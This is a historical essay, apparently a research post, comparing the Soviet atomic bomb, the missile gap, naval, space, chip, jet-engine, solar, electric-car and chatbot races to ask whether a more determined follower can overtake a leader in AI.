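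The Soviet Union could not use a stolen bomb design without plutonium, and making plutonium required uranium. It had no rich ore. Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly of ore with 50 per cent or more. Soviet troops seized a stock of uranium in defeated Germany, which saved at least a year. German specialists also helped, notably Nikolaus Riehl, whose team made uranium metal near Moscow. Steury probably overrates the value of German science, since he says Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. Walker and Wellerstein contradict this.

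British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, later led the British project, so Britain knew at least as much about the bomb as the Soviet Union did. But Britain was short of money and gave the project a lower priority. It decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later. Knowledge alone therefore didn't make a follower fast. The Soviet Union took two years less, probably because it made a much greater effort, helped by a larger country's resources and a government that could force people to work.

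We can't divide the credit exactly between resolve and copying, because a determined government also spies harder. Holloway's estimate suggests that the Soviet Union would have needed six or seven years instead of four without copying. If Stalin hadn't made the bomb a priority, it might have taken as long as Britain's or longer, even with the stolen design.

### Why the test surprised Washington

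American intelligence thought the Soviet bomb was still years away. Steury and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describe successive forecasts that became more precise but less accurate.

| Date of the forecast | When the first Soviet bomb would be ready |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
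| July 1948 | Most likely mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most likely mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the fourth forecast. CIA analysts made the fifth forecast about three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced the test.

The analysts had counted on a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviet program. The United States and Britain had bought up ore around the world, and export controls limited what equipment the Soviet Union could buy. In its July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible".

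It had evidence to the contrary. From late 1946, a chemical engineer in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that his factory was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Such calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Thirty tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. But the analysts didn't believe the Soviet Union had that much ore, so they gave more weight to prewar geological surveys.

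The shortage was real and made the bomb more expensive, but it was a mistake to treat it as a fixed limit. A government willing to mine very poor ore, and to make prisoners do the work, could get around it.

The Soviet Union first tested a hydrogen bomb based on the American principle in November 1955, three years after the United States. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as fission bombs. The gap looks shorter if an earlier Soviet test is counted. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months later, in August 1953, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. However, that Soviet device got most of its energy from fission and was about one twenty-fifth as powerful as the American one.

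Even that comparison depends on the tests chosen, which can put the Soviet Union nine months behind, three years behind or ahead. The American device of 1952 was the size of a building and needed a refrigeration plant. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft. The United States didn't drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft until May 1956, though it already had some that its bombers could carry. Soviet physicists also seem to have copied much less this time, although historians still argue about how much they learned from spies and from the debris of American tests.

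Among the later nuclear powers, China overtook France. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, fourteen months before France.

### What the United States did with its monopoly

Gwern thinks that once the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew nobody else was close to a bomb, they should have asked themselves what they would do after winning. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. During that time it tried to negotiate and built more bombs, but did not try to disarm the Soviet Union by force.

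In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It could inspect any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and the controls set up later.

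Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project, leaving the United States as the only country that had ever built a bomb. If the agreement had then collapsed, the Americans could have started again much faster. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in the same week. These negotiations are the closest precedent for the proposals that the leader in AI should offer its rival a deal from a position of strength, and the Soviet Union was catching up while they went on.

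A few people wanted to use the monopoly more aggressively. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking it before it could build up its own arsenal. Gwern thinks von Neumann's plan could have worked in theory, whatever its other faults, but was never going to happen. In September 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Truman said publicly that the United States did not believe in preventive war. Many Americans thought starting such a war was wrong, and the government also doubted that it would succeed.

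The small arsenal was one reason. According to figures the government later declassified, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Specialist teams needed days to assemble each early bomb. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but it didn't expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or, by itself, to stop the Soviet army from invading Western Europe.

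The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. In June 1948, Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The Americans flew in supplies instead of threatening to bomb Moscow. Stalin might have gone further if the United States had not had the bomb, but the monopoly did not stop him from challenging it.

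In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester examines why the United States didn't use these years to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and he takes seriously the possibility that it could have. A threat might have been enough, since Stalin was cautious about starting a war with the United States. But Stalin had already refused inspections, and a threat to bomb his cities might only have made him want the bomb more. If he had defied the threat, the Americans would have had to attack plants whose locations they mostly didn't know. Even a successful attack would only have delayed the Soviet project unless the United States had also occupied the country or kept inspecting it indefinitely. The CIA also expected the monopoly to last until about 1953, so the government thought it had more time to decide than it did.

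The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949 but had more warheads than the Soviet Union until the late 1970s. The Soviet Union had very few bombs at first, and for years it had no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. Even with three decades of leading in warheads, the United States did not gain control over its main rival. A country's lead can last much longer than its power to dictate terms, if it ever had that power.

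### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later an expert panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were getting ahead in intercontinental missiles. With several hundred, they might destroy most American bombers on the ground and escape retaliation.

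Daniel Ellsberg described the resulting fear in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). In the summer of 1958 he was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force. He wrote that the air force and the CIA then thought the Soviet Union might have several hundred missiles as early as 1959 if it made a crash effort, and almost certainly would by 1960 or 1961. RAND's lights stayed on all night, and Ellsberg worked 70 hours a week. He did not join the pension scheme because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

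In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official US estimate fell to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers. Ellsberg put the number at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, but he had decided not to build the first type of missile in large numbers.

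So the United States had been racing a rival that was barely trying. American analysts correctly saw that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles, but they wrongly assumed that it would. In the 1940s they had made almost the opposite mistake when they looked at Soviet uranium supplies and underestimated how hard Stalin would push. Resolve is hard to judge from outside, even when a mistake would have enormous consequences.

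The United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth, just as it had continued the Manhattan Project after Goudsmit's report. By the later 1960s it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1962, when it had to back down over Cuba. The American build-up helped prompt it to make the effort that the Americans had wrongly attributed to it, and by about 1970 it had more of these missiles than the United States.

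The United States had made a similar mistake over bombers. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the bomber that had caused most of the alarm, and that bomber couldn't reach the American mainland and return. The Soviet Union made this kind of mistake too. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders built the largest such programme in history, partly because they expected the Americans to cheat on the treaty that banned these weapons.

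### Seventeen attempts at a bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union are only two cases, and both were exceptionally powerful. In a 2012 article, *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted 17 countries that had launched a dedicated nuclear weapons project. The seven that started before 1970 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India) all got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Six others had failed, and Hymans left Iran undecided.

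This is surprising if knowledge is the main obstacle, because the later countries could learn from the earlier ones. It is also surprising if resolve is the main obstacle, as four of the later programmes show.

Pakistan and North Korea seem to be good examples of determination. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get one of their own. He started the project in 1972 as the country's leader, after India had defeated Pakistan in a war. Pakistan was probably able to build a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in 1998. North Korea kept its programme going through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

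But Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya wanted the bomb too, and for most of the period they had far more money. Gaddafi reportedly tried to buy one from China around 1970, long before Libya could hope to make its own. Iraq fought a long war with Iran and regarded nuclear-armed Israel as an enemy. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam expanded his secret nuclear programme. By 1991 he had spent a fortune and employed thousands of people, but Iraq had produced far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

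Libya's failure is especially informative because Libya tried to copy a programme that had worked. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from his job in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to make its bombs. Khan's network later sold Libya the same kind of technology and a Chinese bomb design. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had only a few centrifuges working, and inspectors found many parts still in their crates.

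Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that the main difference between bomb projects that succeed and those that fail is management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and engineers to solve problems together over many years. It works best when their leaders respect their professional judgement and leave them alone. In countries with weak institutions, a dictator tends to choose managers for loyalty, demand quick results and punish people who bring bad news. In Iraq, Saddam jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the country's best nuclear physicists, then released him to run part of the weapons programme. In China, Hymans thinks, senior officials protected the scientists from political campaigns well enough for them to do their work.

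If he is right, resolve may even do harm, because a ruler who desperately wants a bomb is more likely to interfere, set impossible deadlines and frighten his scientists into hiding problems. This resembles the worry that a Chinese government determined to win in AI would take over companies that had done well without it.

Other explanations fit some of the evidence. The later countries faced export controls, inspections and sometimes air strikes, which the first seven mostly did not. They were also poorer and less industrialised on average. Iraq might have succeeded if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. It is also easy to find bad management in a project that has already failed, and critics found the same problem in Ding's account of good institutions.

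Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes in *Unclear Physics* (2016), also blames weak institutions, but she thinks Saddam often supervised his scientists too little rather than too much. Gaddafi had dismantled so much of the Libyan state that it could hardly carry out any complicated project.

The Soviet program is another problem for Hymans, because its scientists worked under Beria, who could have had them shot, and still got the bomb in four years. Perhaps Beria understood that he couldn't replace them and let them make the technical decisions. North Korea is harder to explain. Its first test produced a very small explosion, which fit the theory, but in 2017 it tested a bomb at least several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Harsh rule and bad management may have slowed North Korea down, but it had enough resolve to keep going for decades.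 Determination seems to have been necessary for these countries to finish, but it doesn't distinguish them from the countries that failed.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear weapons give followers an unusually good chance because old designs are still useful. The Soviet copy of a four-year-old American bomb could destroy a city, and a country with a few deliverable bombs can deter a country with thousands, unless AI eventually overcomes nuclear deterrence. A follower in AI may have to keep up as the leader improves, because a model that only matched the best ones of four years ago would be a poor defence against the newest.

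Nuclear weapons also can't design better weapons, so the American lead could not reinforce itself. The United States produced 170 bombs in four years of nuclear monopoly, but a leader that spent four years with the only AI able to greatly speed up research might produce something no rival could match. The American failure to benefit from the nuclear monopoly therefore doesn't prove that a leader in AI would fail too.

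Other differences make it easier to follow the leader in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Someone who stole a bomb design still had to make plutonium, the most expensive part of the project, while a stolen AI model can run on chips the thief already has. The runner-up in AI can also sell its models, whereas a country halfway to a bomb has only spent money.

Rich uranium ore in the 1940s was like advanced chips today, in that the leader controlled most of the supply and expected the shortage to hold back its rival. The Soviet Union made up for the shortage by mining lower-grade ore. China could similarly use less advanced chips, but it may find it harder to make enough of them. The CIA's mistake shows the risk of assuming that controls are working just because they should.

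Finally, nuclear weapons were easier to monitor than AI is. In September 1949, a few days after the Soviet test, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it, and by 1961 satellites could photograph missile sites. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but they can't show how good the models inside are or whether a government is trying to build superintelligence. A mistake like the missile gap could therefore last longer in AI, and the leader might keep racing even if its rival had never really started.

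## In other technological races, did the side that wanted it more win?

Once people know who won a race, they tend to say that the winner wanted it more. Suppose 100 companies each stake everything on a new technology and 20 succeed by luck. A historian who studied only those 20 would find that they were all very determined and might conclude that determination explained their success, even though the 80 that failed were just as determined.

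To test whether resolve matters, we need evidence of it from before the result, and we must include races that the determined side lost. Useful signs are the share of its budget that a side committed, the priority its leaders gave the goal, and whether it carried on after setbacks. None is completely reliable, because leaders announce priorities they don't fund, a rich country can spend heavily on something it hardly cares about, and a government may persist with a failing project because nobody wants to admit the mistake.

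### Britain and Germany build battleships

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed navy laws that aimed to give it two-thirds as many battleships and other large warships as Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a faster ship with the firepower of two or three older battleships. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explain that the Dreadnought made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. German shipyards had little more than ten years' experience building warships, but they matched the new type within three to five years and improved on it in some respects. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit their targets with 2.45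 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

Germany came close to matching Britain's number of dreadnought battleships but never caught up. According to History Learning Site, Britain had built eight by the end of 1909 and Germany seven. Over the next five years Britain built 21 more and Germany ten. In 1914 Germany had 59 per cent as many as Britain, short of the two-thirds it had planned.

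There is good early evidence that Britain was the more determined side. In 1909 its government proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for warships and old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and the government went through an election and a constitutional crisis to pass it. In February 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, said that a navy was a necessity for Britain but "more in the nature of a luxury" for Germany. Britain imported most of its food, so losing control of the sea could have starved it. Germany had France and Russia on its borders, and it cut its naval budgets as a land war became more likely.

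The British and German economies were about the same size by 1913, so Britain's advantage in ships didn't come simply from being richer. Britain spent roughly twice as much on its navy as Germany did. But it also started with a larger fleet and the world's largest shipbuilding industry. Because Britain had both the head start and the greater determination, we can't tell from this race whether determination would have overcome a head start.

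### A goal that neither side was near

The side that started behind won the space race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, hit the Moon with a probe in 1959 and put the first person into orbit on 12 April 1961. Eight days later President Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was any space programme in which the United States could win.

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so both sides would have to build a new one. He thought the Soviets could probably win a race to put a laboratory in orbit, because their existing rockets might be good enough. In May, Kennedy made the Moon landing a national goal, and choosing such a distant goal made the Soviet head start matter much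 less.

The United States took the Moon race seriously enough to raise NASA's share of federal spending from less than 1 per cent in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966, the highest it has ever been. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. It continued after a fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967, and two astronauts walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

The Soviet leadership approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and spent far less than the United States. It also divided the work between rivals. Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched the first satellite, was to land a crew on the Moon, while Vladimir Chelomei's bureau worked on flying one around it. Korolev quarrelled about fuel with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, and had to turn to a designer of aircraft engines. His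 rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders never tested the whole stage on the ground. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972.

The United States was the more determined side in the race to the Moon, and it won after starting behind. But its economy was also about twice as large as the Soviet Union's, and its Air Force had started work in the 1950s on the engine that later powered the Moon rocket. An equally determined Soviet government would still have struggled to match Apollo.

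Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union more than he wanted to explore space. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space." In September 1963 he even suggested a joint expedition to the Moon. This kind of resolve fades once a country has won. By 1969 NASA's share of the federal budget had already fallen by almost half, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. Winning the Moon race brought the United States great prestige but did not keep the Soviet Union out of space, where it launched the first space station in 1971.

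### Trying to catch up in computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The computers were meant to reason logically from stored knowledge, using many processors at once, and people would talk to them in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take the lead in computing from the United States. The US military responded by spending about $1 billion over ten years on its own programme.

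Japan's project lasted until the early 1990s and cost roughly $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel machines, but very few people wanted them. The project depended on special hardware and an approach called logic programming. Ordinary processors improved so fast that they soon did most jobs more cheaply, and logic programming turned out not to be the way to build capable AI. In 1992 the ministry offered to give the software away.

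Judged by its stated priorities, Japan was the more determined side, but it spent only $400 million over a decade. IBM alone was spending several billion dollars a year on research and development by the end of the 1980s. A larger budget might have produced faster machines, but it would not have helped much if the project had chosen the wrong approach.

The same ministry had recently done much better with memory chips. From 1976 to 1980 it organised a project in which five Japanese companies shared research on how to make denser chips, at a cost of about ¥70 billion. The American company Intel had introduced the first successful DRAM, now the usual type of memory chip, in 1970. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were investing more than their American competitors and had most of the world market, and in 1985 Intel stopped making DRAMs. The companies knew that each new chip would store four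 times as much as the last, and they competed to make it cheaply and with few defects.

Japan then lost the market to a poorer and equally stubborn challenger, South Korea. Samsung announced in 1983 that it would make memory chips. It started with a design licensed from the American company Micron and lost money for several years, but it kept building factories even when prices fell and competitors cut back. By 1992 it was the world's largest maker of these chips. Samsung is one of the best examples of resolve beating a head start, because it committed publicly and took losses long before anyone could know it would succeed.

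The Soviet Union also gave computing a high priority, but it fell further behind. In the 1960s it turned Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, into a centre for microelectronics. According to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), the minister in charge gave his engineers three months to make an exact copy of an American chip. In late 1967 the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which customers had been using since 1965. The first copies came out in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successors.

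Copying works badly when the leader improves quickly. The number of components on the best chips doubled about every two years, so if a country needs five years to copy a chip, its copy will have less than a fifth as many components as the newest original. Soviet factories also struggled with impure materials and unreliable equipment, and Western export controls made better equipment harder to get. The Soviet government had built a hydrogen bomb and put the first person into orbit, so it knew how to pursue a goal. But a chip industry has to produce millions of reliable devices and then replace them with better ones every few years.

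### China's jet engines

China has been working on advanced engines for fighter aircraft since the 1980s. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that political scientists' usual objection to his work was that where there is a will, there is a way. He thinks this was closer to the truth in 1910 than it is today.

His explanation, developed with Andrea Gilli, is that weapons have become vastly more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If we start from 300 components, the number of components grew a thousandfold, but the number of pairs that might interfere with each other grew about a millionfold, from 45,000 to 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that cause trouble. Tiny faults also matter. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an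 eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar.

Gilli and Gilli argue that this makes copying harder in two ways. The follower needs specialised laboratories, machines and workers before it can use what it has copied. When Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, for example, Soviet machine tools weren't accurate enough to make them. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. The United States itself once needed ten years and more than $90 million to recreate a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the staff had left.

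China's experience up to 2019 fits this argument well. Chinese hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. But its J-20 stealth fighter still had older, weaker engines when it entered service in 2017, 12 years after the comparable American F-22. The engine its designers had intended to use exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later they reportedly still hadn't found the main cause.

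The gap has narrowed since then. In 2016 the government combined dozens of companies and research institutes into the Aero Engine Corporation of China and gave it billions of dollars. Wong (2025), in *How Beijing built arms industry to rival the West*, reports that less than ten years later the newest Chinese stealth fighters were entering service with Chinese engines. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* says that a new version of the J-20, with the engine its designers had wanted from the start, went into mass production in 2026. The article gives the engine's maximum thrust as 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for each of the American F-22's two engines and 191 for the newer F-35's single engine.

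High thrust doesn't show that an engine is reliable. An earlier Chinese fighter engine reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, while the Russian original lasted 400. Nobody outside China has published similar figures for the new engine. A second VietNamNet article, *Siêu tiêm kích J-20A so găng F-22, F-35*, still puts the F-22 ahead in all-round stealth and the F-35 ahead in combining data from different sensors, though it credits the J-20 with the more modern radar.

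Gilli and Gilli were right that determination could not make the work quick, but they now seem to have been too pessimistic about the engine. China kept funding it for about 40 years, despite repeated failures, and seems to have succeeded. China also had a fixed target. The United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, and in 2017 the air force found that restarting production would cost $10 billion. A follower that needs 20 years to match an aircraft has a much better chance if the leader hasn't replaced it by then.

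Gady also asked the two researchers about the anti-ship missiles that threaten American aircraft carriers. A missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that China is building its own carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggests it doesn't think missiles are enough. His answer is reasonable if China wants to operate far from home, but missiles might be enough if it only wants to keep American ships away.

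### The machines that print advanced chips

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The machines need light of a very short wavelength, which they make by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. The mirrors that direct this light onto the chip have to be extraordinarily smooth.

ASML spent about €6 billion over 17 years on research into extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon, which had led the lithography market when ASML was small, gave up on the technology. ASML delivered its first two EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped pay for the research because they needed the machines. Chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until 2019.

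Since China can't buy these machines, it has made building its own a national priority. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

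If China took as long as ASML did to go from a prototype to mass production, it would get there in 2038. It may well be faster, since it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. But ASML could buy the best lasers and mirrors from specialists in Germany and the United States, and China has to make its own. The long leads Arbel and Tokson mention, in this equipment and in stealth aircraft, may not be permanent, but they have already lasted much longer than any company's lead in AI.

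### Solar panels and electric cars

China overtook the earlier leaders in solar panels. Bell Laboratories in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Japanese companies led the market around 2000, and a German company, Q-Cells, was briefly the world's largest manufacturer. China became the largest producer in about 2008. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of manufacturing, and that China had invested over $50 billion in new capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe.

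China already led in making solar panels when Beijing named renewable energy a strategic industry in 2010 and began paying a national subsidy for solar electricity in 2011. The central government's resolve may explain why the lead became so large, but not how it began. In the 2000s Chinese companies exported nearly all their panels, mostly to Europe, where German subsidies had created a large market. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech, one of the first big producers, in 2001 with money from the local government in Wuxi. Companies like his could buy complete production lines from Western suppliers.

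The evidence of early resolve is much better for electric cars. In 2000 Wan Gang, a Chinese engineer working for Audi in Germany, advised China's government to concentrate on new kinds of car because foreign companies were too far ahead in petrol engines. A national research programme began in 2001, and Wan became minister of science in 2007. The results were poor for years. Of the more than 19 million vehicles sold in China in 2012, only about 13,000 were electric or plug-in hybrid.

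The government kept paying, and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated its support at $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. China passed the United States in annual sales of these vehicles in 2015. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold about 2.3 million fully electric cars, compared with 1.6 million for Tesla, the company that had done the most to make them popular.

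China had tried just as long to catch up in petrol cars. From the 1980s it required foreign carmakers to work with Chinese partners, hoping the partners would learn from them. Chinese companies improved, but they didn't overtake the foreign companies until batteries and electric motors replaced the engines and gearboxes that foreign companies were good at making. China already made huge numbers of batteries for phones and laptops, and BYD had begun as a battery company. As in the Moon race, a determined challenger did best where the leader's experience mattered less.

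### Google against Facebook and OpenAI

Google's pursuit of OpenAI is a recent example of a race between companies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to The New York Times. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot contained a mistake about a telescope, and the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories. By August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT came out, an experimental version of Google's Gemini model had the highest rating on Chatbot Arena.

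Google invented the transformer, so it was trying to recover a lead, and it was much richer than OpenAI. Alphabet made a profit of $60 billion in 2022, while OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $28 million. It is hard to say that Google wanted to win more than OpenAI did, because Google was defending its search business and OpenAI had no business besides AI.

Google had tried something similar before and failed. In 2011 it launched a social network, Google+, to compete with Facebook, and its new chief executive, Larry Page, reportedly tied part of every employee's bonus to the company's success in social products. Facebook took the threat just as seriously. Antonio García Martínez, who worked there, recalled in *Chaos Monkeys* (2016) that Mark Zuckerberg ended a speech to his staff by quoting a Roman senator's demand that Carthage be destroyed. People stayed on Facebook because their friends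 were there, and Google closed its network to the public in 2019.

Google tried hard to compete with both Facebook and OpenAI, and it was richer than either. The main difference was that network effects protected Facebook but not OpenAI, so Gemini's success doesn't show that Google wins whenever it really tries.

### Twelve races compared

In the table, the "more determined side" is the one with stronger early evidence of determination. The "richer side" is the country with the larger economy at the time, or the company with more money.

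| Race | Early leader | More determined side | Richer side | Winner | How long the early lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1906–14 | Britain | Britain | About equal | Britain | Throughout |
| Moon landing, 1957–69 | Soviet Union | United States | United States | United States | About 8 years |
| Memory chips, 1976–86 | United States | Japan | United States | Japan | About 15 years |
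| Memory chips, 1983–92 | Japanese companies | Samsung | Japanese companies | Samsung | Less than 10 years |
| Fifth-generation computers, 1982–92 | United States | Japan | United States | United States | Not lost |
| General computing, 1967–91 | United States | Soviet Union | United States | United States | Not lost |
| Stealth fighters and their engines, since the 1980s | United States | China | United States | United States so far | 34 years until China had a stealth fighter in service |
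| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | China | China | ASML so far | Not lost |
| Solar panels | United States, then Japan and Germany | China, though the evidence is mostly late | United States | China | About 50 years |
| Electric cars | United States and Japan | China | United States | China | About 7 years by number sold |
| Social networks, 2011–19 | Facebook | Hard to say | Google | Facebook | Not lost |
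| Chatbots, since 2022 | OpenAI | Hard to say | Google | Nobody for long | 20 months |

In ten of the races, one side seems to have been more determined, and that side won six. It started behind in nine of the ten and won five of those nine. Coin flips would produce at least five wins in nine half the time. The richer side did no better, winning four of the nine national races in which one side was clearly richer. That count treats Samsung's race as national, and it rises to five if the wealth of ASML's American and German suppliers is counted as ASML's. The early leader kept its lead in five of those ten races.

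Nine races are too few to show much. Even if they were a random sample, five wins would be compatible with determined challengers winning anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent of the time. They aren't, because people write about races that were dramatic or had a surprising result, and rarely about a challenger that tried hard for two years and then gave up. The record also depends on which races are included. Adding China's attempt to overtake foreign carmakers in petrol engines, for example, would make it five wins out of ten.

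Some of these judgements could also be reversed. The United States cared a lot about computing during the Cold War, so perhaps neither side was clearly more determined. If China eventually overtakes ASML, a defeat for the determined side will become a victory. In two of the other defeats, the losing side may not have tried hard enough. Japan spent less on the Fifth Generation project than its speeches suggested, and the Soviet Union put its military ahead of its civilian computer industry.

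There is still a weaker pattern: the challengers that won spent heavily over many years, in contests where the leader's experience didn't decide the outcome. Kennedy picked a goal for which both sides needed a new rocket. Makers of memory chips and solar panels could buy or license much of the technology and then compete on cost. Electric cars made decades of work on petrol engines less valuable. Determined challengers did worst when they bet on the wrong approach, as Japan did in 1982, or had to repeat years of trial and error while the leader kept improving. China's engine programme suggests that a country can overcome even the second problem if it keeps paying for long enough.

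AI resembles both groups. Its chips are like jet engines, because the factories and skills take many years to build, while its models are more like solar panels, because the knowledge spreads more easily. Gilli and Gilli expected copying to become even harder as weapons came to depend more on software. That may be right for a fighter's software, which has to work perfectly with one aircraft, but rivals have copied new kinds of AI model within months. A determined follower should therefore find it easier to stay close in models than to catch up in chips.

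### Ambition as one condition among several

In *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), Michael Mazarr of RAND and his colleagues looked for the causes of success over much longer periods. They studied societies including ancient Rome, industrial Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, and identified seven characteristics that the successful ones had in common. One was "national ambition and will". The others were a shared national identity, opportunity for people from all backgrounds, an active state, effective institutions, a society that learns and adapts, and a diversity of people and ideas.

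Mazarr argues that these characteristics help most in combination, and that too much of one can do harm. An ambitious country without good institutions may waste its effort, and one that is too ambitious may exhaust itself in wars it can't sustain. This fits Soviet computing quite well. The state was active and its leaders were ambitious, but they chose one foreign design for the whole country to copy, so engineers with other ideas had little chance to show that theirs were better.

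The study can't show how much ambition mattered compared with the other six. It also has the same hindsight problem as the stories about determined companies, because the researchers knew which societies had flourished before they decided which had been ambitious. And Rome and Britain had generations to build institutions that could make use of their ambition, while a government that becomes determined to win in AI may have only a few years.

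## Which side wants AI leadership more now, and does racing change that?

In past races, the best evidence of resolve was what a side gave up before it knew the result. In AI, resolve has to be judged separately for companies and governments. American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, though by late 2026 at least one Chinese company was investing about as large a share of its revenue as American companies were. The two governments seem to want different things, so it is hard to say which wants "AI leadership" more.

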